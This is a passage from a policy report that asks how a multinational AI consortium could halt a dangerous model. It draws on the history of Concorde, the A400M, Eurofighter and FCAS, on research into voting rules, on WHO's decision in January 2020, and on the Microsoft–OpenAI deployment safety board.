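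The dispute over plant closures in 2006 and 2007 is a closer match to the end of the A380 in 2019, because jobs were at stake both times. Closures stalled while governments held vetoes, but Airbus could end a whole programme once the vetoes were gone. However, saving a plant in France could mean closing one in Germany, whereas ending the A380 affected both countries at once and gave them less to fight over. The reform clearly removed governments' power to obstruct, but it is much less certain that they would have used it in 2019.

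Commercial pressure favoured stopping the A380 because customers had abandoned it, but a dangerous AI system could still be in high demand when some partners want to switch it off. A board free of government vetoes could stop such a system by majority vote, but it could just as easily vote to keep selling it.

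## Concorde, the A400M and the joint fighter: when partners could not agree to stop

Airbus could end the A380 within weeks because it needed no government's consent. Governments that build aircraft together have often found it harder to stop. The treaty for Concorde, a supersonic airliner, bound Britain and France to continue unless both agreed otherwise, so each had a veto on stopping. In the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned European fighter, every new stage needed an agreement, which gave the main partners a veto on continuing. Partners in the Eurofighter, an existing combat aircraft, have a veto on use because they can block the sale of finished aircraft to a foreign buyer. The customers of the A400M, a military transport aircraft, had a contractual right to cancel it but chose to pay more and continue.

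### Concorde: a treaty with no way out

Britain and France signed the Concorde treaty on 29 November 1962. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has seven short articles. It requires the two governments to share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally, under the supervision of a committee of officials. It contains no cost limit or procedure for either side to leave.

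Owen (2002), in *Concorde*, combines cabinet papers with the recollections of people who worked on the project, several of whom remembered that the omission of a break clause was deliberate. One official had asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, why there wasn't one. Thorneycroft replied that nobody could begin such a big joint project "on the assumption that you are going to stop". Eileen Denza, then a junior Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the British had omitted the clause because they expected the French to back out.

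Britain was the partner that tried to leave Concorde. In 1962 officials had expected development to cost £150–170 million. By June 1964 the estimate was at least £275 million, according to a secret briefing for the prime minister, now in The National Archives. That month the Conservative cabinet decided that withdrawal was not politically practicable. It planned another review for later in the year, but the Conservatives lost the October election.

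The new Labour government inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and wanted to cut "prestige projects". Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, learned of the plan to cancel Concorde only the day before the cabinet approved it and failed to change his colleagues' minds. On 26 October 1964, ten days after taking office, the government announced that it wanted to re-examine the project urgently. Jenkins flew to Paris three days later to explain. His most senior official wrote that if ministers had wanted to cause "the maximum breach with the French Government", they had succeeded admirably.

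*A Treaty too Far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) recounts that ministers then discovered they had inherited a full international treaty rather than a commercial agreement. France could sue in the International Court of Justice at The Hague. The government's law officers advised that Britain would lose and might have to pay about £200 million. Denza researched the precedents and found that a court would make Britain compensate France for the cost of the withdrawal. France could then finish the aircraft with Britain paying half the bill, and take all the credit.

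Jenkins told the House of Commons in November that the treaty did not provide for any payment if one side ended it (Hansard (1964)). That was true, but a court would then decide the amount. He also worried that whenever the government later refused to spend money on something, its opponents would bring up the £200 million it had thrown away. Ministers gave up after a third formal French note, and on 20 January 1965, 12 weeks after the announcement, Jenkins told Parliament that Britain would stand by the treaty.

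### Whether France would have sued

Nobody tested France's threat to sue. Jenkins later heard high-level hints, which he could not verify, that the third note was France's last attempt and that France would have let the project die without going to court. But Handel Davies, a British official who dealt closely with his French counterparts, had no doubt that they were ready to sue. M. J. Michell, who joined the Concorde team in 1969, gathered many years later that the French ministry's lawyers had expected to lose. France also had no engine that could power the aircraft, so finishing it alone would have been difficult.

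Jenkins came to believe that a confidential approach in 1964 could have ended Concorde by consent, because the French had serious doubts of their own. If he was right, joint cancellation was in the winset until the British announcement made it humiliating for France to agree. A partner who wants to stop a project may therefore do better to ask privately first, at least when there is time.

British ministers reviewed Concorde every three to six months, looking for a way out. In January 1968 the cabinet considered an estimate that cancellation might save £200 million. But the government would owe British firms about £50 million in cancellation charges and might owe France up to £200 million in damages. On those figures, leaving would save money on average only if the chance of paying full damages was below 75%. The attorney general could find no legal grounds for leaving and advised the cabinet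 to wait until 1969, when poor sales might provide them.

By March 1969 the attorney general thought there was a "fifty-fifty chance" that withdrawal would lead to unacceptable costs, according to the British government's history blog in *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019). But the cabinet had expected to spend another £100 million by then. If its forecasts had held, only £100 million would have been left to save, against £50 million in charges and an even chance of £200 million in damages. Waiting had improved the legal position but used up much of the money that leaving could have saved. (In reality the forecasts kept rising, so there was probably more left to save than this.)

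Tony Benn, the technology minister, had agreed with his French counterpart on what would count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which would allow the partners to end the project. Early in 1974 a joint committee of officials concluded that such a change had occurred, because the market for Concorde had almost disappeared. That July, ten years after the first cabinet review, the British prime minister and the French president took 15 minutes to agree to complete 16 aircraft and commit to no more. The two national airlines, the only customers, in effect received 14 of the aircraft free.

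Concorde cost British taxpayers about £880 million, more than four times the damages ministers had feared, although inflation and devaluation account for part of the difference. Even by June 1966 Britain had spent only about £40 million. Stopping in 1964 would almost certainly have been cheaper if France had stopped too. If France had finished the aircraft and won in court, Britain might have paid nearly as much as it did and received no aircraft.

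Sir Burke Trend, the cabinet secretary, advised in 1966 that future agreements of this kind should set a cost ceiling, so that partners could reconsider if spending passed it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted in 1973 that the governments had committed to the whole project at once, without stages at which either could withdraw. Yet when an MP asked whether the government would seek a three-month notice clause, the minister replied only "No" (Hansard's *Anglo-French Concorde Agreement*).

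### The A400M: a right to cancel that the customers did not use

The A400M contract gave its customers an exit that the Concorde treaty lacked. In May 2003 Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Turkey ordered 180 aircraft for about €20 billion through OCCAR, a European agency that buys weapons for several governments at once. A country that left on its own would owe heavy penalties, according to a French Senate report of February 2009. But if the first flight, due in January 2008, was more than 14 months late, the customers could abandon the programme and recover what they had paid, according to *The Airbus A400M* (2009), published by the defence news site Bruxelles2.

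OCCAR could use this right to cancel the whole programme or individual aircraft (Defense Technology News (2009)). The customers controlled OCCAR's decisions through a programme board, which had to agree unanimously to any change to the programme and to anything that affected its cost. Cancelling the whole programme would have done both, so it probably needed every customer's consent. One country might still have been able to drop its own aircraft.

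On 9 January 2009 Airbus and its parent company, EADS, announced that A400M deliveries would start about three years late and asked to renegotiate the timetable and some of the technical requirements. The customers would gain the right to cancel at the start of April. On 12 March defence ministers meeting in Prague agreed to propose a three-month moratorium (Bruxelles2 (2009)). The customers would not cancel during the moratorium but would keep the right to do so afterwards.

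Experts from the customer countries used the time to examine the programme and found that it was still feasible if the companies met certain conditions. The ministers then gave themselves another month, according to their statement in Zona Militar's *Ministers Postpone Decision by One Month*. Negotiations over a new contract followed, and in November EADS (2009) described them as entering a "difficult last phase". The aircraft finally flew in December.

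EADS had considered cancellation "very unlikely" from the start (FlightGlobal's *A400M negotiations on hold as termination deadline looms*), with good reason. The French senators estimated that France's 50 aircraft would cost about €8 billion, while American aircraft with the same total capacity would cost around €12 billion. The programme also supported some 40,000 jobs, by EADS's count, mostly in the countries buying the aircraft. A refund would have left the customers without transport aircraft they needed and their factories without that work.

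The customers also disagreed about compensation for the delay. France was willing to give it up in return for a firm timetable, but Germany was not. Germany had been the most reluctant partner from the beginning. An earlier contract, signed in December 2001, never took effect because the German parliament did not approve it, and Germany returned only after cutting its order from 73 aircraft to 60.

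In January 2010, The Independent reported that Airbus had given the governments until the end of the month to agree to share the losses on the A400M. An independent audit had put the overruns at up to €11 billion. Airbus could refuse to continue just as its customers could, and its threat was probably more credible than theirs because each additional aircraft seemed likely to lose it money.

The two sides settled in March 2010. The customers raised the price by €2 billion, waived their claims for the delay and provided another €1.5 billion in exchange for a share of future export sales (EADS 2010). EADS accepted €1.8 billion in losses on top of the €2.5 billion it had already set aside, according to Bruxelles2's *The A400M comes out of the tunnel* (2010). The two sides reached the deal 14 months after the delay was announced and took another 13 months to sign the contract amendment (EADS's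 *A400M contract amendment finalised with customer nations*, 2011).

South Africa had also ordered A400Ms but was not one of the seven partners. It cancelled in November 2009 because the price had risen so much (Al Defaiya's *EADS Strikes A400M Finance Deal* (2010)). It had no partners to consult and far less of its own industry at stake. The partners' programme survived, and in June 2025 Airbus (2025) announced an agreement with them to secure production for the foreseeable future.

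### Eurofighter: a veto on who may use the aircraft

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain each make different parts of the Eurofighter Typhoon; Germany, for instance, makes the centre of the fuselage. When Britain sells a Typhoon abroad, the German parts need German export approval, so Germany can block the sale even if the other three partners support it. The partners' own air forces can keep flying their Typhoons while a sale is blocked.

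Germany held up the sale of 48 Typhoons to Saudi Arabia for more than five years. Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum with Britain about buying the aircraft in March 2018. Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October, and Germany stopped arms exports to the kingdom the following month. In July 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz ruled out an early decision to allow the sale. The German government changed its position in January 2024, after Saudi Arabia shot down missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired at Israel.

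Turkey said in November 2023 that it wanted 40 Typhoons. Britain and Spain were in favour, but Germany withheld approval. In April 2025, a few weeks after Turkey arrested the mayor of Istanbul, the German press reported that Olaf Scholz's outgoing government had blocked the sale. Friedrich Merz's new government approved it in July, 20 months after Turkey's announcement, and Turkey ordered 20 aircraft from Britain that October.

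In both cases the others could not outvote Germany and had to wait until it changed its mind. Germany also had little to lose by using its veto. Britain assembles the aircraft it sells and would have lost most of the work on a blocked sale, whereas German factories would have lost only their share of the parts. A partner in an AI consortium might get a similar veto if every government had to license the joint model before it went to a new customer. That could keep the model away from a dangerous user, but it would not help if the model was dangerous even when only the partners used it.

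### FCAS: companies that governments could not overrule

France and Germany launched FCAS in 2017 to replace the French Rafale and the Eurofighter, and Spain joined later. Singsit (2026) describes it as a $115bn programme in *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme*. Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale, was to lead work on the fighter itself, with Airbus representing Germany and Spain.

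Dassault and Airbus could not agree on how much authority the lead company should have. Dassault wanted the final say over the design and the choice of suppliers. The three countries were to have equal shares and Airbus represented two of them, so Dassault complained that it could not lead a partner that could outvote it. Airbus refused to become a subcontractor. The governments' needs also differed, since France wanted an aircraft that could carry its nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier.

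The governments had divided the programme into stages, each with its own contract, so work would end with each stage unless they agreed on the next one. They agreed on one stage in 2021, but the companies argued over it until December 2022. The next was to produce a flying demonstrator. The French and German leaders intended to settle the dispute by the end of 2025, missed that deadline and kept negotiating into 2026.

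On 8 June 2026 France and Germany announced that they were abandoning the joint fighter because Airbus and Dassault still could not agree. A French presidential official said the Germans had decided that "it was not possible to put any further pressure on the companies concerned" (Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*). Germany could not impose a deal on Airbus because it had neither a veto nor a majority there, and a family controls Dassault. The companies were therefore veto players, although only governments could formally end the programme.

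Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* notes that the split came eight years after Airbus and Dassault agreed to work together. Dassault's chief executive had spoken publicly of a "plan B" in March 2021, so more than five years passed between the first serious doubts and the decision. Much of that time went into attempts to save the project. No partner had to prove that the project should stop, and no vote was needed once the governments gave up looking for a compromise.

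Leaving the joint fighter project cost fairly little. The French defence minister told parliament that France could use almost all of the €2.5 billion invested so far to keep working on its own fighter. Two days after the announcement, Airbus was launching a separate project with German backing (Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026)). In late October it was seeking a deal on the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026). By December 2026 the joint project was over, France was continuing without Germany, and Germany had yet to settle how it would get a new fighter.

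### The price of stopping

| Programme | What happened without agreement | Who could block what | Cost of leaving or refusing | Time from serious doubt to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | Work continued | Either government could block an agreed stop | Perhaps £200 million in damages, plus cancellation charges | 7 months to the decision to stay, 10 years to the limit of 16 aircraft |
| A400M | The contract continued | Probably any customer could block cancellation of the whole programme | Penalties at first; from April 2009 a refund, but no aircraft | 14 months to the rescue deal |
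| Eurofighter exports | No sale | Any partner government could block a sale | Lost orders, mostly for the seller | Over 5 years for Saudi Arabia, 20 months for Turkey |
| FCAS | No next stage | France, Germany, Airbus or Dassault could block continuation | Low, since partners could reuse their research | About 5 years, or 11 months from the final dispute |

These times are not comparable measures of how hard it was to stop. Germany could refuse an export licence in a day, and the table shows how many years it took to change its mind. The FCAS partners spent most of their five years trying to continue. Concorde is the only case in which one partner wanted to end the whole project and found that it could not.

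Britain stayed in Concorde partly because nobody knew what leaving would cost. Ministers had to guess whether France would sue and how much a court would award, and they gave most weight to the worst case. A founding agreement for an AI consortium could set the price of leaving in advance and waive it if, for example, costs pass a ceiling or a system fails a safety test. The A400M contract had a similar provision for lateness, which at least forced the builder to open the programme to the customers' experts.

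A waiver is of limited use to partners who depend on the product. Governments whose hospitals and armies relied on a joint model would be in much the same position as the A400M's customers, who could have got their money back but still needed aircraft. Having an older model ready to switch to at short notice might make a threat to stop more credible than any refund would.

Making it easy to leave also carries a risk. The FCAS joint fighter programme gave way to separate national efforts. If partners in an AI consortium could leave with copies of the model, a dispute over safety might likewise end with several projects instead of one, and the most worried partner would have no say in the others.

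Founders could reduce both problems by charging a partner that leaves for good and requiring it to give up its copies, while letting any partner that stays call a temporary suspension without owing damages. Britain had no such option in 1964 and could stop paying for Concorde only by persuading France to agree or by breaking the treaty.

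## Do differences between partners slow decisions? Statistics and experiments

Concorde and the joint European fighter had different stopping rules, but they also differed in politics, money and technology. A few cases like these cannot show how much of a delay came from the rules and how much from differences between the partners. Political scientists have therefore studied thousands of laws and dozens of peace operations, and experimenters have assigned voting rules to groups of volunteers. Most of this evidence concerns adopting laws, and very little concerns decisions to stop something. Adopting a law resembles halting a system that keeps running unless the partners act.

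### Coalition governments and their reforms

Tsebelis, the founder of veto player theory, ran its first large test in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999). He counted significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He then compared the counts with each government's ideological range, the left–right distance between its two most extreme parties. The theory treats parties in between as absorbed, meaning they should make no difference. Governments with a wider range produced fewer significant laws, as he had predicted.

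There were only 75 such laws, about five per country. In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) recorded about 5,600 reforms of welfare, labour, tax and economic policy in 13 countries over 20 years. Their sources were more than 1,000 country reports, mostly by the Economist Intelligence Unit. When they analysed all governments together, ideological range had no measurable effect.

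The range did have an effect in minimal winning cabinets, coalitions that lose their majority if any party leaves. As it grew from the smallest to the largest in the data, the predicted number of reforms in these cabinets fell from about 21 a year to 14. There was no such effect in oversized coalitions, which have a party to spare, or in minority governments, which need opposition votes. This fits Tsebelis's earlier result from 75 laws, which was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets.

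Tsebelis counted every governing party as a veto player, because ignoring a coalition partner does political damage even when its votes are unnecessary. The larger study suggests that governments can often withstand this damage. Distance between partners seems to matter when the others cannot proceed without a partner's consent. A consortium member whose money and chips the others could easily replace may be more like a party whose votes the coalition doesn't need, whatever its rights under the founding agreement.

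Angelova and colleagues also describe mixed results elsewhere. Veto players constrained labour market reform in 20 democracies, but ideological range had only a weak effect on significant bills in Ireland. A study of how 17 countries ratified international labour conventions found no support for the theory.

Governments also introduced 21–26% more reforms in recession years, depending on the statistical model, and about a fifth fewer in election years. The recession result fits the earlier point that a shock can soften vetoes. A consortium might struggle to change its halting rule while several of its members are holding elections.

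Counting reforms, however, gives a small change to unemployment benefit the same weight as a major one and leaves out failed attempts. Angelova and colleagues partly allow for how much a government wanted change by measuring its distance from its predecessors, but the count can still fail to distinguish a contented coalition from a deadlocked one.

### How quickly the European Union legislates

European Union (EU) records allow a more direct test because they show when the European Commission proposed a law and when the Council, where member governments vote, adopted it. Depending on the subject, the Council needs either unanimity or a qualified majority, in which larger countries have more votes.

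Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, studied 5,183 proposals made between 1984 and 1994 for binding laws. The median proposal took 156 days, but one on value-added tax took nearly ten years. They estimated that proposals needing unanimity took 4.8 times as long as those needing a majority, after allowing for policy area, type of law, year and the European Parliament's role.

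Schulz and König explain the delay with the core, the set of policies that are safe from change, which shrinks when a decision needs fewer votes. If seven governments sit at positions 1 to 7 on a scale and must agree unanimously, every policy between 1 and 7 is safe. If five votes are enough, only policies between 3 and 5 are. They assume that governments will still try to change policies inside the core by winning over the holdouts with compromises and favours on other issues, which takes time. A wider core should therefore mean fewer and slower decisions.

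Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote* (1999) had been less positive about the EU's reforms. His sample was smaller but went back further, and it included only directives, which set goals that each country must write into its own law.

| | Golub | Schulz and König |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,262 proposed directives, 1974–95 | 5,183 proposals for binding laws, 1984–94 |
| Majority voting instead of unanimity | 74% less time in 1974–79, 13% less afterwards | 79% less time |
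| Formal role for the European Parliament | 147% or 174% more time, depending on its powers | 286% more time |
| New member states | No measurable effect | Not tested |

Each side had reasonable complaints about the other's data. Schulz and König objected that directives made up less than a fifth of EU legislation and that Golub had not accounted for differences between policy areas. Golub had criticised an earlier version of their work for mixing important laws with routine ones and for starting in 1984, too late for a proper comparison with the years before the reforms.

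The disagreement matters most for the Single European Act of 1987, which extended majority voting but also gave the Parliament a larger role. By Schulz and König's figures, replacing unanimity with majority voting and a formal role for the Parliament would shorten the wait by about a fifth, whereas by Golub's figures for the years after 1979 it would roughly double the wait. A consortium that replaces its members' vetoes with one held by an independent safety board could be making a similar exchange, which may be worthwhile but won't necessarily speed up decisions.

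Golub also disputes the standard view, which Tsebelis shares, that the 1987 reform freed the Council from national vetoes. If vetoes had been holding back old proposals, the Council would have adopted many very old ones at once after the reform, and the average age of new laws would have jumped. Instead, it fell to a record low. Golub concludes that governments were already using majority votes in the 1970s where the treaties allowed them.

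### More members, or more distant ones

Golub expected new members to slow the Council down, but found no effect when Greece joined in 1981 or when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986. A country must accept the existing laws before it can join, so newcomers may have resembled the members already there, which would fit the absorption rule. Golub (2007) used a different statistical model and data from the EU's whole history, and found that enlargement had sped up decisions on the most important types of law. Hertz and Leuffen reached the opposite conclusion in *Too Big to Run?* (2011), so the effect of the number of members alone remains unsettled.

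The Parliament is a better example of a distant newcomer. Schulz and König argue that it wanted closer European integration than any government did, which put it outside the Council's core. Its involvement slowed decisions, as the theory predicts, but it also brought extra readings and committees that would take time even if everyone agreed.

Researchers have had more trouble measuring the distance between governments. Golub's 1999 article reports a "Thatcher effect", in which directives took 38% longer under unanimity and 362% longer under majority voting after Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister in 1979. The majority voting result is odd for veto player theory, because Britain could not block a majority decision alone. The Thatcher variable also covers every proposal from 1979 onwards, so it would pick up anything else that changed that year and is weak evidence that one difficult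 partner caused the delay.

König (2007) gives better support, finding that extreme differences in preferences slowed decisions. The study used member states' positions to examine all Commission proposals from 1984 to 1999. It also found that lawmaking was slowing significantly, even though majority voting helped.

Some of the remaining dispute is about statistics. Many proposals are still waiting when a study ends, and leaving them out makes the process look faster than it is, so researchers use survival models, which can include them. A voting rule's effect may also change while a proposal waits. König (2008) recounts that he and Schulz rejected Cox regression, a popular model, for this reason. In their data, majority voting made early decisions much more likely, but after about 300 days proposals under either rule had similar chances of adoption, so majority voting may do little for a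 dispute that is already stuck.

Despite these quarrels, Häge (2012) notes that existing studies agree on one point: the possibility of a majority vote speeds up Council decisions.

### Slow groups may choose strict rules

Even that agreement leaves doubt about cause and effect. EU treaties keep unanimity for subjects on which governments most fear being outvoted, such as tax, and decisions on those subjects might be slow under any voting rule. Schulz and König controlled for broad policy area, but such broad categories cannot capture how much a particular law matters to a particular government.

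The problem is worse when researchers compare whole organisations, because founders choose the rules to suit themselves. In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) collected the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting.

Small groups and security organisations were the most likely to choose unanimity. An organisation with five founding members had roughly an even chance of choosing it if it worked outside security and economics and had no major power among its founders. With 15 members the chance was about one in four, and above 40 it was close to zero. Working on security raised the probability by 48 percentage points. An AI consortium of a few governments worried about national security would have both features, so its founders would probably want vetoes.

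Differences between members should matter too. According to Forethought, Posner and Sykes's *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014) is the source of the expectation, mentioned in the case of CERN, that similar states settle for lower voting thresholds. A stricter rule protects a state from being outvoted and exploited, and members of a mixed group need that protection more.

Blake and Payton's data record the number of founders and their field of work, not how much the founders differed, so they do not test that prediction directly. The founders' average level of democracy made no measurable difference. Tallberg and Vikberg (2024), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, likewise note that earlier studies found little evidence that members' political systems shape an organisation's design.

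If Posner and Sykes are right, though, strict rules will look slow even if they cause no delay. Suppose that groups with similar members take two months to decide and mixed groups take six, whatever the voting rule. Suppose also that the two kinds of group are equally common, and that 80% of the mixed groups choose unanimity, compared with 20% of the similar ones. Groups with unanimity will then take 5.2 months on average, and the others 2.8. A researcher who compared only the rules would blame unanimity for a delay that came entirely from the members' differences.

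Selection can also hide a real effect. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied institutions such as upper houses of parliament and found that those with strong vetoes were more likely to be weakened or abolished unless their political make-up consistently matched that of the other chamber. The strong vetoes that survive are therefore often those that rarely obstruct decisions, and a study of only the surviving vetoes would underestimate the damage a veto can do.

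Formal rules don't always show how members decide in practice. Gould (2016) stresses the growing use of consensus, in which members adopt a decision without a vote if nobody objects, and notes that Blake and Payton's data do not record it separately. A council that could vote but never does may be about as slow as one that needs unanimity, or it may be faster if members stop objecting once they see they would lose a vote.

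### Experiments that assign the rule

An experimenter can avoid the selection problem by assigning each group its decision rule. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed the same filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of 12 people. Juries that needed unanimity deliberated for well over two hours on average, while those that needed only eight votes took about an hour and a quarter. The juries that needed unanimity also discussed the evidence more thoroughly.

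Bargaining over money also causes delay. In Miller and Vanberg's *Group Size and Decision Rules in Legislative Bargaining* (2015), one member of a group proposed how to share a sum, and a rejected proposal led to another costly round. First proposals failed more often under unanimity and in larger groups. More people had to agree, and many of them refused anything less than an equal share, even though refusing was expensive.

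The evidence on accuracy is more favorable to unanimity than the strategic voting model predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey gave each volunteer a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Under unanimity, many volunteers whose clue pointed to innocence still voted to convict, as the model predicts. But larger groups convicted fewer innocent defendants, whereas the model predicts that they would convict more.

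Goeree and Yariv's *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without discussion before the vote. When volunteers could talk, they mostly shared what they knew and made better decisions under every rule, and much of the difference between the rules disappeared. This held even in groups whose members had partly conflicting interests.

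These experiments are the best evidence that requiring unanimity itself slows decisions, because the groups did not choose the rule. They are much weaker evidence of how long the delay would be in a consortium. The students played for small sums and had no ministers to consult, and they had less reason to hide a private clue than a company whose main product is under suspicion.

### Differences between companies

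Research on international joint ventures usually measures survival, because companies seldom publish how long their boards take to decide. *What Differences in the Cultural Backgrounds of Partners Are Detrimental for International Joint Ventures?* (Barkema and Vermeulen, 1997) followed 828 foreign investments by 25 Dutch multinationals between 1966 and 1994. Joint ventures were less likely to last when the partners' national cultures differed in their tolerance of uncertainty or in how far ahead people plan, while other cultural differences did less harm.

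Those two differences could easily affect a decision to halt. Partners who disagree about how much uncertainty is tolerable will read the same ambiguous safety test differently, and a partner with a long horizon may accept a pause that another would reject. Still, national culture is a crude measure of what a particular company wants. Park and Ungson (1997) found that rivalry between partners predicted the break-up of American electronics firms' joint ventures better than the partners' nationalities did.

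Selection affects this work too. The Dutch companies were less likely to form joint ventures, and more likely to set up their own subsidiaries, in countries where these two differences were large. The joint ventures they did form were probably the more promising ones, so the figures may understate the trouble these differences cause. Survival is also hard to interpret, because a joint venture may end when one partner profitably buys out the other, or survive for years because the partners cannot agree to close it.

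### Friends in the African Union

Most of these delays would be far too long in an emergency. Heidi Hardt's *Time to React* measured how quickly four regional organisations launched 61 peace operations between 1991 and 2009. The Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014), a review of the book, reports that the African Union was the fastest, averaging 3.8 months from a request by the host government or the UN to the start of the operation. The European Union was the slowest at six months, despite having far more money and soldiers.

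Hardt interviewed 50 ambassadors and attributes the difference mainly to informal ties. African Union ambassadors settled disagreements in corridors and over dinner, and one described colleagues as "family". EU ambassadors spent more time in formal meetings. Decisions came faster where most ambassadors considered themselves friends.

Friendships between ambassadors could even soften a veto. After Kosovo declared independence in 2008, Serbia threatened to end the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's mission there. The Serbian ambassador, who had got to know other women ambassadors at a regular lunch, pressed her government to let the mission continue.

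With only four organisations, it is hard to separate the effect of friendship from that of other differences between them. The African Union's Peace and Security Council has 15 members and can fall back on a two-thirds vote, whereas EU governments normally needed unanimity to launch an operation. That could explain part of the gap. According to the review, Hardt also did not allow for the kind of operation, although sending a few civilian advisers is an easier decision than sending an armed force. A fast deployment is also of limited use if the soldiers arrive without rifles.

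A simpler explanation is that like-minded states act faster. A researcher interviewed in Maastricht University's *Ad hoc crisis responses* argues that temporary coalitions often outperform formal organisations because their members share a goal and have no bureaucracy to go through. But the African Union's members are hardly more alike than the EU's, so similarity cannot fully explain speed either.

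Crises do not reliably make governments abandon consensus. Rozenberg et al. (2018) argue that the EU kept looking for compromise during its years of crisis and passed fewer laws as a result. *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026) argues that national leaders speed up EU lawmaking when they name a proposal as a priority at a summit.

### The World Health Organization in January 2020

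A single official with the power to act can still wait for a committee. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency. The Director-General must first consult an expert committee but does not have to follow its advice, and no government has a veto.

The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus in China and split roughly in half over whether to recommend an emergency declaration. Some members thought it was too early, and they disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, did not declare an emergency. The committee met again on 30 January and recommended a declaration, and Tedros made it the same day. By then, confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to about 7,800.

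The experts had very little time and very new data. In *Time frames*, Eijking (2026) argues that advice produced to meet a demand for timely knowledge differs in substance from other expertise. A committee that normally waits for firm evidence may hold off because it has none, even when waiting is the riskier choice.

The committee's split in January 2020 worked like a veto because Tedros chose to treat it as one. As Director-General, he already had the formal power to declare an emergency without a consensus, and he used it in July 2022, when the committee on mpox split nine to six against a declaration. In January 2020 he also depended on China for information and access, and an official in that position has good reason to want the experts' backing.

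The week's delay probably mattered less than the delay by governments that followed. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because many countries waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024), which examines the 2014 Ebola outbreak, separates the time taken to recognise a crisis, to decide on measures and to carry them out. The week WHO lost falls under the second of these stages, and the month many governments lost falls under the third.

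An AI consortium could avoid a similar wait by specifying what happens when its committee is divided. Its agreement might require the director to suspend a system whenever at least a third of the safety advisers recommend it, and allow the director to do so when fewer do. The agreement could also offer milder options than a full stop, such as cutting off outside users while tests continue. WHO's members have since added a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, but not the intermediate warning that some of the experts wanted in 2020.

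### Standing rules and emergency acts

The case for majority voting is fairly strong for standing rules, such as the test score at which operators must stop a system. Both the EU studies and the experiments support it, and the groups in the experiments did not choose their own voting rules. The evidence that differences between partners cause delay is weaker, and it is most convincing where every partner must consent. Founders who expect to disagree should probably spend less effort on limiting the number of members than on deciding whose consent each change will need.

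Even the faster procedures are too slow for emergencies. Most of the proposals in Schulz and König's data needed only a majority, and the median wait was still five months. Somebody therefore has to be able to act without a vote, and the WHO case suggests that the founding agreement must also make that person willing to act.

Governments can give a director that power and still keep their vetoes over the halting rule. Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish pooling, in which states give up their vetoes, from delegation, in which states hand tasks to an independent staff. They note that an organisation with a strong secretariat may keep the national veto.

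## Who has been able to stop AI models so far

No multinational consortium is known to have halted a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The closest examples come from the United States. Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a joint board to review models before release, and OpenAI later gave one of its own committees the power to stop releases. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, withdraw its two strongest models, although it had no seat on Anthropic's board.

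### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft could build them into its own products, so either company could release the same model to the public.

Microsoft described its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI in a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. Any model that crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release or later use in products. Staff documented how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, sometimes with help from outside testers. By the time of the paper, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also did its own safety review of each product.

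Neither company seems to have published the board's membership, its voting rule or what happens when the two sides disagree, so outsiders can't tell who the veto players were. Either company could have blocked a release if both had to approve it, but neither could if the board only gave advice.

The evidence for the best-known test of the board's authority comes from press reports. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 is compatible with this, because the review could have taken place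 after the test but before the public release in March 2023.

If the report is right, OpenAI's objection failed because Microsoft already had the model and the computers to run it, so it didn't need OpenAI's help. Microsoft could perhaps have argued that a limited trial was neither a release nor a deployment. Founders of a consortium could rule out that argument by requiring approval before anyone outside the project uses a model, for any purpose.

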